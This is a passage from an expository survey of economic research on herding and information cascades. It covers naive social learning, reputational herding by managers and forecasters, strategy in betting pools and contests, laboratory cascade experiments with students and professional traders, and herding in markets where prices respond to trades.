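All of these results assume that people know when others are copying. In the urn game, the third person has to realise that the first two guesses reveal two balls, and the tenth that nine identical guesses reveal no more than two. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied naive followers, who understand that others have private signals but treat each choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own signal. If 100 diners in a row pick restaurant A, a rational newcomer counts at most two signals, while a naive one counts 100.

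Eyster and Rabin applied the idea to a setting where rational people do very well. Signals are unbounded, and each person announces an exact probability. The latest announcement sums up all the evidence so far, so a rational person combines it with her own signal and ignores the earlier ones. A naive person adds up all the announcements. The third person therefore counts the first signal twice, once from the first announcement and once from the second, which already included it. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. If the first few signals happen to mislead, later evidence may never outweigh them.

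In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive groups became practically certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. By the tenth person, 11% of naive followers gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational ones. Eyster and Rabin also proved that naive followers always end up certain of one answer or the other. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found and repaired a gap in that proof without changing the conclusion.

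Someone who starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule correctly will be 99% sure of the wrong answer at most one time in 99. Rational herds can often be wrong, but only when their members are unsure, so if a group is often both wrong and certain, its members must be reasoning incorrectly.

Watching others can make naive followers worse off on average, which never happens to rational people. Suppose the penalty for an inaccurate probability is the fourth power of the error. In the simulated setting, naive followers have an average penalty of about 1/9 in the long run, while a person who ignores all evidence and always answers 50% has a penalty of 1/16.

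Correcting for copies can mean giving some people's opinions negative weight. Suppose one person announces odds of 2 to 1 on A. Two others hear her but not each other, and after adding their own signals, both announce 4 to 1. Multiplying all three gives 32 to 1, but this counts the first person's signal three times. The right answer is 4 × 4 ÷ 2, or 8 to 1. A rational listener must divide by the first person's odds, so the more confident she was, the less confident the listener should be, given what the other two announced. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a later result by Eyster and Rabin that rational people would imitate only to a limited extent in virtually all settings, and would often do this kind of reverse imitation. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin doubt that people reason this way when they see all their neighbours pick the same restaurant, stock or drug.

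In the original urn game, where everyone has the same precision, naive people make the same guesses as rational ones, but their beliefs differ, and this matters when something disturbs the cascade. After ten A guesses in a row, a rational person puts the odds on A at 4 to 1, while a naive person, who treats the guesses as ten independent signals, puts them at 1,024 to 1. If one b ball were then drawn in public, a rational group would start using its own signals again, but a naive group would keep guessing A. An expert with a precision of 0.9 and a signal for B should break the cascade, but a naive one would join it.

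## Reputation and prizes as reasons to follow or differ, 1990 to 2006

In the cascade models, people care only about being right. Fund managers, analysts and executives also care what employers and clients think of them, and contestants care about beating each other. Either motive can lead someone to join or leave a crowd against her own judgment.

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. Because the others are also trying to win, a reader who wants the prize has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, rather than pick the faces that she or most people find prettiest. Keynes argued that share prices work similarly. It makes no sense to pay 25 for a share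 you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. Skilled players might well pick the same faces, but their agreement would be evidence about the other entrants and very little evidence about beauty.

Keynes also wrote that long-term investors who answer to committees, boards or banks look eccentric. People think them rash if they succeed and show them little mercy if they fail. He concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

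### Why agreement can look like ability

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows how reputational herding, or following others to look competent whatever one believes, could occur even if employers are perfectly rational. In the model, managers ignore substantial private evidence and mimic other managers, which is bad for society but good for their own standing in the job market.

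In the model Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each is either able or weak, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. An able manager gets an informative signal and a weak one gets noise. Two able managers always get the same signal, even when it is misleading. Employers see both choices and how the investment turns out, then judge how likely each manager is to be able.

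Suppose half of all managers are able, able managers' signals are right two-thirds of the time, weak managers' signals are right half the time, and the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If both managers simply acted on their signals, Bayes' rule would give these probabilities that the second manager is able:

| | Second manager right | Second manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both made the same choice | 0.63 | 0.55 |
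| They made different choices | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The probability that the second manager is able is 0.50 before the managers choose. It rises if they fail together and falls if the second manager succeeds alone, as Keynes said. In the model, two able managers never disagree, so if they disagree, at least one of them is weak. If they make the same mistake, they may both be able and have had the same bad luck.

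Suppose the first manager invests and the second gets a signal against investing. The two signals cancel, leaving a 50% chance of success. If the second manager refuses to invest, her reputation is equally likely to become 0.44 or 0.22, an average of 0.33. She does better by investing, because employers can work out that she would have invested whatever her signal. They therefore learn nothing about her, and her reputation stays at 0.50.

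The second manager's imitation may lose her employer money. If the investment earns 100 when it succeeds and loses 120 when it fails, the first manager's favourable signal makes it worth about 8 on average. The second manager's unfavourable signal lowers that to a loss of 10, but she invests anyway. Any managers after her also copy the first, so they are all right only as often as he is, 58% of the time. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that the model keeps the investment's price fixed, and that it is unclear how much changing prices would reduce the harm.

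### How much depends on shared mistakes

Scharfstein and Stein believed their result required able managers to make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are plausible when they come from events nobody could foresee. For example, every competent analyst might recommend an airline the month before a volcano grounds its planes. Shared mistakes are less plausible if the best analysts are good because each learns things the others miss.

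If the managers' signals are independent, employers can ignore the first manager when they judge the second. With the same numbers as before, the second manager's reputation becomes 0.57 if she is right and 0.40 if she is wrong. When the two signals cancel, she is equally likely to be right whether or not she copies the first manager, so she has nothing to gain by copying.

But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the model, showed that this indifference arises only because success and failure were equally likely at the start. If success began with a 55% chance, two conflicting signals leave it at 55%, and the second manager can expect a slightly better reputation if she invests (0.49 against 0.48). So she copies the first manager, even though able managers share no mistakes. Even when the starting odds are equal, a long enough line of managers will herd.

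This is much like an information cascade, because a manager who wants to look right backs the more probable outcome. Unlike someone in a cascade, though, she ignores how much money is at stake. With a 55% chance of success, she will invest even if success earns 100 and failure loses 130, which costs her employer 3.5 on average.

Shared mistakes aren't necessary for reputational herding, but they make it worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example in which managers sometimes receive conclusive proof of whether an investment will succeed. If managers' signals are independent, they report this proof and the group eventually learns the truth. If able managers make the same mistakes, the second manager may suppress proof that the first was wrong, because contradicting him would suggest that one of them is weak. She is most likely to do this when the first manager has a strong reputation and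 able managers are only a little better than weak ones.

### Managers who know how good they are

Managers who don't know their own ability are equally likely to copy others whether they are skilled or unskilled, so none of this yet predicts that skilled people will behave differently from anyone else.

*Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) models analysts who forecast company earnings and have some idea of their own ability. They publish forecasts closer to earlier expectations, and to other analysts' forecasts, than their own evidence justifies. Weaker analysts have more reason to imitate because they want to pass for stronger ones.

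Ottaviani and Sørensen consider the extreme case in which every manager knows for certain whether she is able. Able managers then act on their signals, while weak managers, who have no real evidence of their own, only sometimes back the favourite. With the same numbers, independent signals and public evidence that already gives the investment a 75% chance of success, weak managers back it about 59% of the time. An able manager with a signal against it still puts the chance of success at 60%. She would invest if she cared only about being right, but she follows her signal and doesn't invest.

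But she refuses, because weak managers lean towards the favourite, which makes being right about it less impressive. Her reputation would be 0.53 if she backed the investment and it succeeded, but 0.62 if she opposed it and it failed. If she was wrong, her reputation would be 0.45 after opposing the investment and 0.36 after backing it.

Most people have only a rough idea of how good they are. In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) found that managers herd if they know nothing about their own ability, but anti-herd, or systematically choose away from the crowd, if they know enough about it.

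Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated how much self-confidence a manager needs in order to dissent. In the first example, able managers share their mistakes and a manager who copies keeps a reputation of 0.50. Suppose the second manager has private reasons to think she is able, and employers understand that only confident managers dissent. If she puts her chance of being able at 0.6, dissent would leave her with a reputation of 0.43, so she copies. If she puts it at 0.8, dissent would leave her with a reputation of 0.67, so she dissents. She needs to put her chance of being able above 0.67 before she will dissent. With independent signals, that threshold is only 0.51, so a manager barely more confident than average would dissent.

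But once dissent is a sign of confidence, less confident managers have a reason to dissent too, and some contradict their predecessor when they ought to follow. This wastes information just as copying does, and it means an employer can't assume a dissenter is skilled.

People learn about their ability from experience, so Avery and Chevalier's result suggests that beginners should herd and veterans should differ from others. Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996) seems to predict the opposite, but the two predictions are compatible because this paper is about how managers respond to new evidence on their own choices, not to other people's choices. The manager in the model wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, since a talented person would have good information and act on it boldly. Later she becomes too cautious,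 because a change of plan would suggest that her earlier decisions were wrong. A veteran could therefore resist both following other people and changing her own plans.

The kind of skill matters too. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005) modelled administrators whose skill lies in carrying out solutions. These administrators know their own ability and all see the same information about the firm's problems, yet they choose tasks without using any of their private information, and may pick tasks that don't suit the problems. For people who pick investments, self-knowledge seems more likely to encourage dissent, and Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that American share funds that followed the crowd performed worse than those that went against it.

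### Caution in the middle

Conformity can be most common among people of middling skill. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, studied managers who know more about their own ability than the market does and who can choose between the industry's standard practice and a better innovation. Most stick with the standard practice, and only the very good and the very bad choose the innovation.

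Employers can judge a manager more accurately if she follows standard practice. When the whole industry has a bad year, they can see that the standard practice did badly for everybody. They have no such comparison for an innovation, so they may mistake bad luck for incompetence.

Suppose employers dismiss any manager whose measured ability is below 50. They can measure a manager's ability to within 5 points if she follows the standard practice, but if she innovates, the measurement is 20 points too high or too low, with equal probability. A manager with a true ability of 60 is safe with the standard practice but has a 50% chance of losing her job if she innovates, so she follows the standard. A manager at 40 is certain to lose his job under the standard practice, so he innovates, which gives him a 50% chance of keeping it. A manager at 80 is safe either way and can choose the innovation because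 it is better.

Sociologists had long suspected a similar pattern in social status, with people in the middle conforming most. Phillips and Zuckerman (2001), in *Middle-Status Conformity*, argued that people at the top are secure enough to break conventions, people at the bottom are excluded whatever they do, and those in the middle have something to lose. They found this pattern among Silicon Valley law firms deciding whether to practise family law and among investment analysts deciding whether to issue "sell" recommendations.

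Status is a poor proxy for skill, because a firm can keep its prestige long after its work has got worse. But if conformity is greatest in the middle for skill as well as status, a study that compares the top half of a profession with the bottom half could find no difference, even though skill has a strong effect. Comparing the best with the average would suggest that skill reduces conformity, while comparing the average with the worst would suggest the opposite.

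Other models don't predict that people at the bottom will break away. In *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), financial intermediaries with good reputations pay for private information and those with poor reputations copy. Copying is easier when regulators make funds disclose their holdings more often, so rules that protect investors may also encourage herding. This model differs from Zwiebel's partly in what weak managers can gain. A weak manager who can still pass for competent does better by copying, but one who is about to be found out needs to gamble.

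### The value of being the only one

A manager may also want to look better than her colleagues. In Effinger and Polborn (2001), *Herding and anti-herding*, an expert is most valuable to employers when no other expert is able. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, the experts may herd.

In the first example in this section, if both managers acted on their signals, agreement would mean a 40% chance that both were able and a 20% chance that only the second was. Disagreement would mean a 33% chance that only the second was able and no chance that both were. The second manager would therefore look better by disagreeing if employers valued a unique talent at more than three times a shared one. But if she always opposed the first manager, employers would learn no more about her evidence than if she always copied him.

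Explicit pay schemes can have similar effects to reputation. Bikhchandani and Sharma discuss a 1996 model by Maug and Naik, in which a fund manager earns more when her own investments do well and less when a benchmark, such as a share index or a group of other investors, does well. If she can see what the benchmark investors have bought, she moves her portfolio towards theirs, partly because they may know something and partly because matching them protects her pay. Employers may still want such a contract because it rewards effort and puts off incompetent applicants, though Admati and Pfleiderer found in 1997 that the usual benchmark contracts do neither when managers choose among several risky assets.

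### Protecting a lead

In a contest, whether to copy depends on the score. Suppose two quiz contestants face a last question that has two possible answers and is worth more points than the leader is ahead by. Both think one answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the leader can see her rival's answer before giving her own, she should copy it, because they will then both gain the points or both miss them, and she will win. Her rival can win only by giving a different answer and being right.

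If they answer at the same time, each has to be unpredictable. The leader does best by giving the likelier answer 60% of the time, and her rival does best by giving it 40% of the time. The leader then wins 76% of the time. Her rival mostly gives the answer he thinks is probably wrong, because the likelier one doesn't help him if she gives it too.

This question would mislead anyone who used it to judge their knowledge, because the leader would be right 52% of the time on average and her rival 48%, although both know exactly the same things. If leaders can see or predict what their nearest rivals will do, copying could also make people at the top of a contest look alike for a reason unrelated to learning or reputation.

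### Sharing a prize

Contests with many entrants often reward differing from the crowd more strongly. Suppose 100 people each pay one unit into a pool, which is split equally among those who pick the winner of a match. The favourite has a 60% chance of winning and the outsider 40%. You choose last, after 90 people have picked the favourite and nine have picked the outsider. If you pick the favourite, you have a 60% chance of getting 1/91 of the pool, so your expected payout is 0.6 × 100/91, or about 0.66 units. If you pick the outsider, you have a 40% chance of getting a tenth of the pool, so your expected payout is 4 units.

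Picking the favourite loses a third of your stake on average, while picking the outsider quadruples it. The outsider is the better pick unless you think the favourite has more than a 90% chance of winning. Even someone with excellent private evidence that the chance is 85% does better to bet against the team she expects to win.

This opportunity exists only because the other entrants' picks are so lopsided. If 60 of the 100 people picked the favourite and 40 picked the outsider, each choice would be worth one unit. People who understood the game would end up close to that split, with many deliberately backing the outsider. They would agree less often than people who simply tried to be right, because those people would all pick the favourite.

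Entrants in betting pools seem to back favourites too often. Metrick (1996), in *March Madness?*, found that people in pools on the American college basketball tournament picked the leading teams more often than was good for their expected winnings. Clair and Letscher (2007), in *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*, worked out the best picks when other entrants concentrate on favourites. In large pools, picks chosen to maximise expected winnings did far better than picks chosen to get the most results right.

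Skilled contestants should sometimes make popular choices, depending on the prizes. In *How to Play Fantasy Sports Strategically (and Win)*, Haugh and Singal (2021) studied daily fantasy contests, in which people pick line-ups of real athletes for a single round of games. They modelled the line-ups that other entrants were likely to pick, and considered two kinds of prize. In top-heavy contests, most of the money goes to a few entrants. An athlete whom everyone owns cannot lift anyone above the rest, so an entrant needs some good picks that others have missed. In double-up contests, roughly the top half of entrants double their money. Someone who expects to finish comfortably in the top half gains little from coming first. Her main danger is that popular athletes she does not own will do well, so she can protect herself by owning many of them. A weaker entrant, who expects to finish just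 below the halfway line, needs a line-up that differs from the others.

Professional forecasters face both kinds of incentive. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen compared forecasters who want to look well informed with forecasters in a contest that only the most accurate can win. If clients take forecasts at face value, the first group move their forecasts towards what everyone already expected. Contestants exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because a forecast far from the crowd is less likely to be accurate but has fewer rivals nearby if it is. Two people with the same evidence and skill could therefore make different forecasts, one cautious and one extreme.

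## Cascades in the laboratory, with students and traders, since 1997

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) was the first paper to document cascades by having people play the urn game for real money. Undergraduates played in groups of six, with a precision of 2/3, and earned money for right guesses. Nobody's pay depended on anyone else's guess, so the main reason for a player to go against her own ball was that the earlier guesses outweighed it. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where this happened.

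Players went against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted it. They also did so nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it, which can only have been a mistake.

*Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) closely followed Anderson and Holt's procedure. Students using the same urns had 52 chances to follow the crowd against the evidence of their own ball, and they did so 47 times. They were wrong in 12 of those cases. This is no worse than Bayes' rule predicts, since a player who ignores a contrary ball to follow two earlier guesses is wrong a third of the time.

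It is harder to tell whether people follow others because they have reasoned correctly. In 73% of the decisions that Alevy and colleagues recorded, the correct guess under Bayes' rule was the urn that the person's own ball favoured, so someone who ignored everyone else would have looked rational in those decisions. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people were using Bayes' rule and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better.

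People also pay for evidence that, in theory, they don't need. In *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged a small price for signals. Only the first player should have bought one, but later players did too. They seemed to overestimate how often earlier players made mistakes, though they bought fewer signals as a cascade went on.

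### Longer sequences

With only six players, a cascade has little time to break. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) used sequences of 20 and 40 players, whose private signals were correct with a probability of either 5/9 or 2/3. In theory, practically every sequence should end in a permanent cascade. A cascade did start in all 322 sequences, but in 297 of them a player broke it. In the 116 sequences with 40 players, the first cascade lasted to the end only 8 times.

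These breaks carried information, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. Anderson and Holt's players defied a cascade roughly 25% of the time when their ball contradicted it and roughly 5% of the time when it agreed. At those rates, if each ball points to the right answer two-thirds of the time, the next player will break a wrong cascade 18% of the time and a right one only 12%. Wrong cascades therefore tend to collapse sooner. Goeree and colleagues found that when a group switched sides, it usually switched to the right answer.

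They explain this with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they expect to lose more money by them, and everyone takes this into account. Someone whose ball contradicts the cascade loses less on average by breaking it than someone whose ball agrees with it, so she breaks it more often. Every choice therefore reveals a little about the chooser's ball, and in a long enough sequence the group's beliefs settle on the truth. Ordinary mistakes can thus lead a group out of a wrong cascade, as very strong signals do in Smith and Sørensen's theory.

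At Anderson and Holt's rates, about 11% of correct cascades would survive another 18 players, and about 1% another 38. With a precision of 2/3, the first cascade lasted to the end in 12 of the 90 sequences with 20 players and 8 of the 60 with 40 players, or 13% of each. This suggests that people become more reluctant to break a cascade the longer it has lasted.

Even people with better evidence than the rest show that reluctance. In *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010), players with more precise signals than others broke only a third of the cascades that their signals contradicted. After five or more identical guesses, players broke only 15%. They also reported more confidence in the crowd's answer as the run of identical guesses grew, as Eyster and Rabin's naive followers would.

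Some of that confidence was probably justified, because a long cascade is stronger evidence than a short one when people sometimes break cascades. At the rates above, each player who goes along raises the odds on the crowd's answer by about 8%, so after ten of them, odds of 4 to 1 become nearly 9 to 1. A player with a precision of 0.85 and a contrary signal should break the cascade at 4 to 1 but join it at 9 to 1. So it is unclear how many of the better-informed players were wrong to follow.

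### Do people follow others too rarely?

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments to test whether people follow others when doing so would earn them more. For each combination of earlier choices and private signal, he counted how often the signal had turned out to be wrong. From this he estimated how much a player would have gained by following the others, without assuming that earlier players had behaved rationally.

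Most people failed to go against their own signal when doing so would have earned them more. The average player went against her signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. In an earlier working paper, Weizsäcker reported that players in these situations earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than random guessing would have earned them. The Overcoming Bias blog post *The Wisdom Of Others*, which quotes the paper's totals of 29,923 decisions and 2,813 participants, concluded that people too often neglect what others know.

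Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker had calculated the earnings from following others. Players knew how likely each urn was and how precise their signals were. Weizsäcker's method in effect replaced these known values with the frequencies observed in each experiment, which can be far from the true values when a situation is rare. In four versions of the game, his method implied that even the first player, who had seen nobody else's choice, should go against her own signal, so it counted some sensible decisions as mistakes.

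A test of Weizsäcker's method used simulated players who understood the game perfectly and made only occasional slips. When following others really was the better choice, these players did so 88% of the time, but the method gave an estimate of 61%.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis using the true values and 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. They found that people went against their own signal 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. The average player needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 to do so, rather than 2 to 1. When following their own signal was the better choice, people followed it 92% of the time.

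By this calculation, when players should have followed others, they earned 87% of the most they could have expected, and when they should have trusted themselves, they earned 93%. The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because a player who guesses at random will earn 75% of the maximum if the better choice is right two-thirds of the time.

In both analyses, people rely too much on their own signals, but the estimates of how much differ. The size of the bias may also depend on the experiment. It nearly disappeared in a later experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, which had almost 20,000 decisions in a single setting. De Filippis and others reported in 2022 that people gave their own signals too much weight only when those signals conflicted with what others had chosen.

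### Traders and students

Most of these experiments used students, who may not behave like professional traders. Alevy and colleagues recruited 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, and compared them with 54 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Professionals and students played separately, in groups of five or six, for 15 rounds, guessing in a random order each round. Students earned $1 for each right guess and professionals earned $4. In some sessions, participants instead started with a sum of money and lost the same amount for each wrong guess.

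Each group played ten sessions. Four used the same urns as Anderson and Holt's experiment. In the other six, the researchers added four *a* balls to each urn, so urn A contained six *a* balls and one *b* ball, and urn B contained five and two. Drawing an *a* ball then multiplied the odds on A by only 1.2, while drawing a *b* ball still doubled the odds on B. Two *a* balls and one *b* ball therefore favoured urn B, although simply counting the balls would suggest A.

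In 441 of the 1,647 decisions, a player applying Bayes' rule would have ignored her own ball if she assumed that everyone before her had reasoned perfectly. Students ignored it 61% of the time and professionals 49%. The table shows how often they did so with each pair of urns, and how often they were then wrong.

| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Original urns: followed others against own ball | 47 of 52 | 33 of 48 |
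| Original urns: wrong after following | 12 of 47 | 10 of 33 |
| Weak-signal urns: followed others against own ball | 99 of 188 | 66 of 153 |
| Weak-signal urns: wrong after following | 25 of 99 | 8 of 66 |

The overall difference in how often the two groups followed others could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 in a comparison of whole sessions). With the weak-signal urns, however, professionals joined significantly fewer wrong cascades. With the original urns they had no such advantage, and when they followed others they were wrong slightly more often than students. The 66 decisions were also not independent, because players in the same round were guessing about the same urn and had often seen many of the same guesses.

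Both groups did badly when counting the balls gave the wrong answer. Students followed others against their own ball in 21 of 54 such decisions, and professionals did so in 16 of 62.

The professionals avoided some wrong cascades by refusing to follow others, but they also missed some right ones, and they did not earn more than the students. Judging by average earnings, professionals were right about 66% of the time and students about 71%, a difference that Alevy and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

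### Why following less can be correct

Under Bayes' rule, the advice to follow others every time assumes that earlier players never make mistakes, so following 49% of the time is not necessarily a poor score. Suppose each of the first two players in the original game tries to guess the urn her ball favours, but mistakenly guesses the other one 20% of the time. Each guess is then right 60% of the time instead of 67%, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2. Two guesses of A give odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of A. If the third player draws a *b* ball, the odds fall to 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53%, so she gains almost nothing by following. If the first two players make mistakes more than about 24% of the time, she should follow her own ball.

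Alevy and colleagues used quantal response equilibrium to estimate how much mistakes mattered with the original urns. If nobody made mistakes, a third player who has heard two guesses of A and drawn a *b* ball should think A has a 67% chance of being right. Allowing for the mistakes people made, the chance was 59% for students and 51% for professionals. In this situation, students followed the first two players about 83% of the time and professionals about 54%. The professionals' choices were therefore about as sensible as the students', given how often the people they played with made mistakes.

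This defence of the professionals is weak in one respect, because the early guesses that were not worth following also came from professionals. Caution may have been a reasonable response to their colleagues' mistakes, but those mistakes hardly suggest expertise. Professionals and students never played together, so the experiment cannot show whether they would respond differently to the same earlier guesses. Mixed groups would be a better test.

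How professionals chose whom to follow is better evidence of skill. For each decision, Alevy and colleagues checked how often each earlier player in that round had obeyed Bayes' rule in previous rounds, and used the record of the least reliable one. For professionals, moving from the worst possible record to a perfect one was associated with a rise of about 47 percentage points in the chance of joining a cascade. Students, by contrast, were less likely to join when this record was better.

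The professionals also improved with practice. Between the first three rounds and the last three, their rate of joining wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2%, and their rate of joining right ones rose from 24% to 46%. Students showed no significant change. The professionals may have had an advantage because they already knew one another from the trading floor, but the improvement suggests that they learned at least some of their skill during the game.

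Everyone in this experiment drew from the same urns, so a trader's ball was no more informative than a student's. Professionals could be more skilled only at judging how informative other people's choices were, and that skill can lead a person to copy more or less, depending on who chose before them. In most cascade theory, by contrast, experts copy less because their own signals are more precise.

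Alevy and colleagues also found that, among the professionals, those who held positions overnight were an estimated 80 percentage points less likely to join cascades than day traders, who close their positions before the end of the day. The size of this difference is very uncertain because only 28 of the 55 professionals gave details of how they traded. The researchers suggest that day traders are used to herding at a fixed price, because several of them often share a large order from an institution. If so, the habits of a particular job may matter as much as general trading skill.

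### Copying when all the evidence is public

In a cascade, people copy because they cannot see what others know. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also copy when they can see all the evidence themselves. The study recruited 606 people for several versions of an urn game. In the main versions, groups of eight guessed about the same urn for 20 rounds. After every guess, each player received a new ball that indicated the right answer 60% of the time.

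In one version, players could see every ball the group had drawn. In another, they could also see everyone's earlier guesses. Those guesses added no evidence, so a player who counted the balls correctly could ignore them. Yet people who saw the guesses were right about 5% more often. They also agreed more, with the majority in each group about 10% larger.

The guesses helped because people often misjudged a close count. When neither colour was more than 14 balls ahead, 73% of choices matched the leading colour if players saw only the balls, and 79% did if they also saw the guesses. When one colour was far ahead, players paid little attention to what others had guessed. Copying in close cases makes sense if people make different mistakes. If seven people independently read a close count, and each is right 73% of the time, the majority's guess will be right 91% of the time. This works only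 if enough of them do their own counting.

Players also answered six puzzles from an intelligence test. Those who got more than half right guessed the correct urn about 9% more often than the rest. When the count was close, they also relied on others' guesses somewhat more than low scorers did (p = 0.004). In both groups, people who relied on others more were right more often. Among high scorers, those above the median for copying were right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for those below it. Among low scorers, the figures were 86% and 70%.

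These comparisons do not prove that copying caused the whole difference, since people who watch others closely may also count more carefully. Six puzzles also measure ability only roughly. Still, the results go against the idea that capable people copy less. People who count well may also be better at noticing when a count is too close for them to trust their own judgment.

Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which players saw only their own balls. These players were right less often by round 20 than players who could see others' guesses were by round 13. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although they had twice as much evidence. When all the balls and guesses were public, the larger groups were right about 10% more often. Players therefore learned some of what others knew from their guesses, but much of the extra evidence in a larger group was lost.

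Watching others does not always help. In a similar experiment with pairs, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no significant benefit from seeing a partner's guesses. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people notice when earlier choices repeat the same evidence. In one version, four people chose at once after seeing the choices of earlier groups. To correct for the repetition, participants would sometimes have needed the reverse imitation that Eyster and Rabin described. They rarely used it, and on average they would have done much better by relying only on their own signals.

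## Herding in markets where prices respond, since 1992

In an urn game, a correct guess pays the same however many people have already made it. But a share's price rises as people buy it, so an investor who follows a crowd of buyers pays a price that already reflects some of what those buyers know. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that in the simplest kind of market this removes the reason to follow, and cascades cannot form.

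Suppose a share will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders arrive one at a time, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and may buy one share, sell one or do nothing. They trade with a dealer, called a market maker, who has no signal and sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50.

If the first trader gets a good signal, she thinks the share is worth 70 on average, so she buys. The market maker infers that her signal was good and raises the price to 70. If the second trader also gets a good signal, he values the share at 84 and buys, and the price rises to 84. If the third trader then gets a bad signal, it cancels one of the good ones, so she values the share at 70. If the price were still 50, she would ignore her signal and buy, and a cascade would begin. But at 84, she would lose 14 on average by buying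 and gain 14 by selling, so she sells.

The same reasoning applies after any number of trades. A trader and the market maker have seen the same trades, so her own signal is the only thing she knows that he doesn't. A good signal puts her valuation above the price and a bad one puts it below. Someone who copies the crowd without any signal can expect to break even.

In the urn game, a weak player should follow a crowd that a strong player should defy, but in this market traders should not follow the crowd, whatever their skill. At a price of 84, a trader whose signals are right only 55% of the time values the share at 82 after a bad signal, and one whose signals are right 90% of the time values it at 38. Both should sell, though the first can expect to earn about 3 and the second about 47.

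### What brings herding back

A market maker who trades only with well-informed people will lose money, so real market makers rely on noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. Noise traders make trades harder to interpret, and Avery and Zemsky found that herding can return if the market maker doesn't know whether anything has happened to change the share's value.

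Suppose there is a 15% chance that an event has changed a share's value from 50 to either 0 or 100. If it has, 95% of traders have signals that are right 70% of the time. If it hasn't, everyone is a noise trader, equally likely to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader with a signal knows that the event has happened, but not whether it was good or bad. The market maker has to allow for the likelihood that recent buyers knew nothing.

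After one purchase, the price rises to only 54. A trader with a bad signal then values the share at 49 and sells. After two purchases, the price is 60, but a trader with a bad signal now values the share at 69 because she thinks both buyers probably had good signals, so she ignores her own signal and buys. A trader skilled enough that her signals are right more than 77% of the time should still sell on a bad signal.

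This kind of herding is temporary because the market maker gradually learns from the trades whether something has happened. Once the price reflects this, traders have reason to use their own signals again. Avery and Zemsky point out that the herding need not distort prices, because the market maker allows for trades revealing less while people are herding. Serious mispricing can occur for a while if the quality of the traders' information is also uncertain, because a run of purchases by poorly informed people copying one another can then look like agreement among experts.

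Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that herding can also occur when everyone knows that something has happened. Such herding requires at least three possible values for the share, enough noise traders, and signals that make extreme outcomes more likely than moderate ones.

For example, suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100. A trader hears that the company has had either a triumph or a disaster. The chance of her hearing this is 50% if the share is worth 0, 10% if it is worth 50 and 40% if it is worth 100. She values the share at 45, so she would sell at the starting price of 50. Then other people buy, until the market maker puts the chances of the three values at 10%, 35% and 55%, which makes the price 72.5. The other purchases suggest that a disaster is unlikely, and her own information suggests that a moderate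 outcome is unlikely. She now values the share at about 78 and buys.

Signals that point to a moderate outcome have the opposite effect. If the three probabilities were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the trader would initially value the share at 60 and buy at a price of 50. When the price reached 72.5, she would value the share at 70 and sell to the crowd. Financial economists call this contrarian trading.

### Experiments with moving prices

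In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino (2005) tested the simplest version of the theory with students in New York and London. The students traded one at a time in groups of 12, each with a signal that was right 70% of the time. In some sessions the researchers kept the price at 50, and in others they updated it after every trade using Bayes' rule. The table covers decisions in which buyers outnumbered sellers by at least two, or the reverse, and the student's own signal pointed the other way.

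| | Followed the crowd | Did not trade | Followed own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Moving price | 12% | 42% | 46% |

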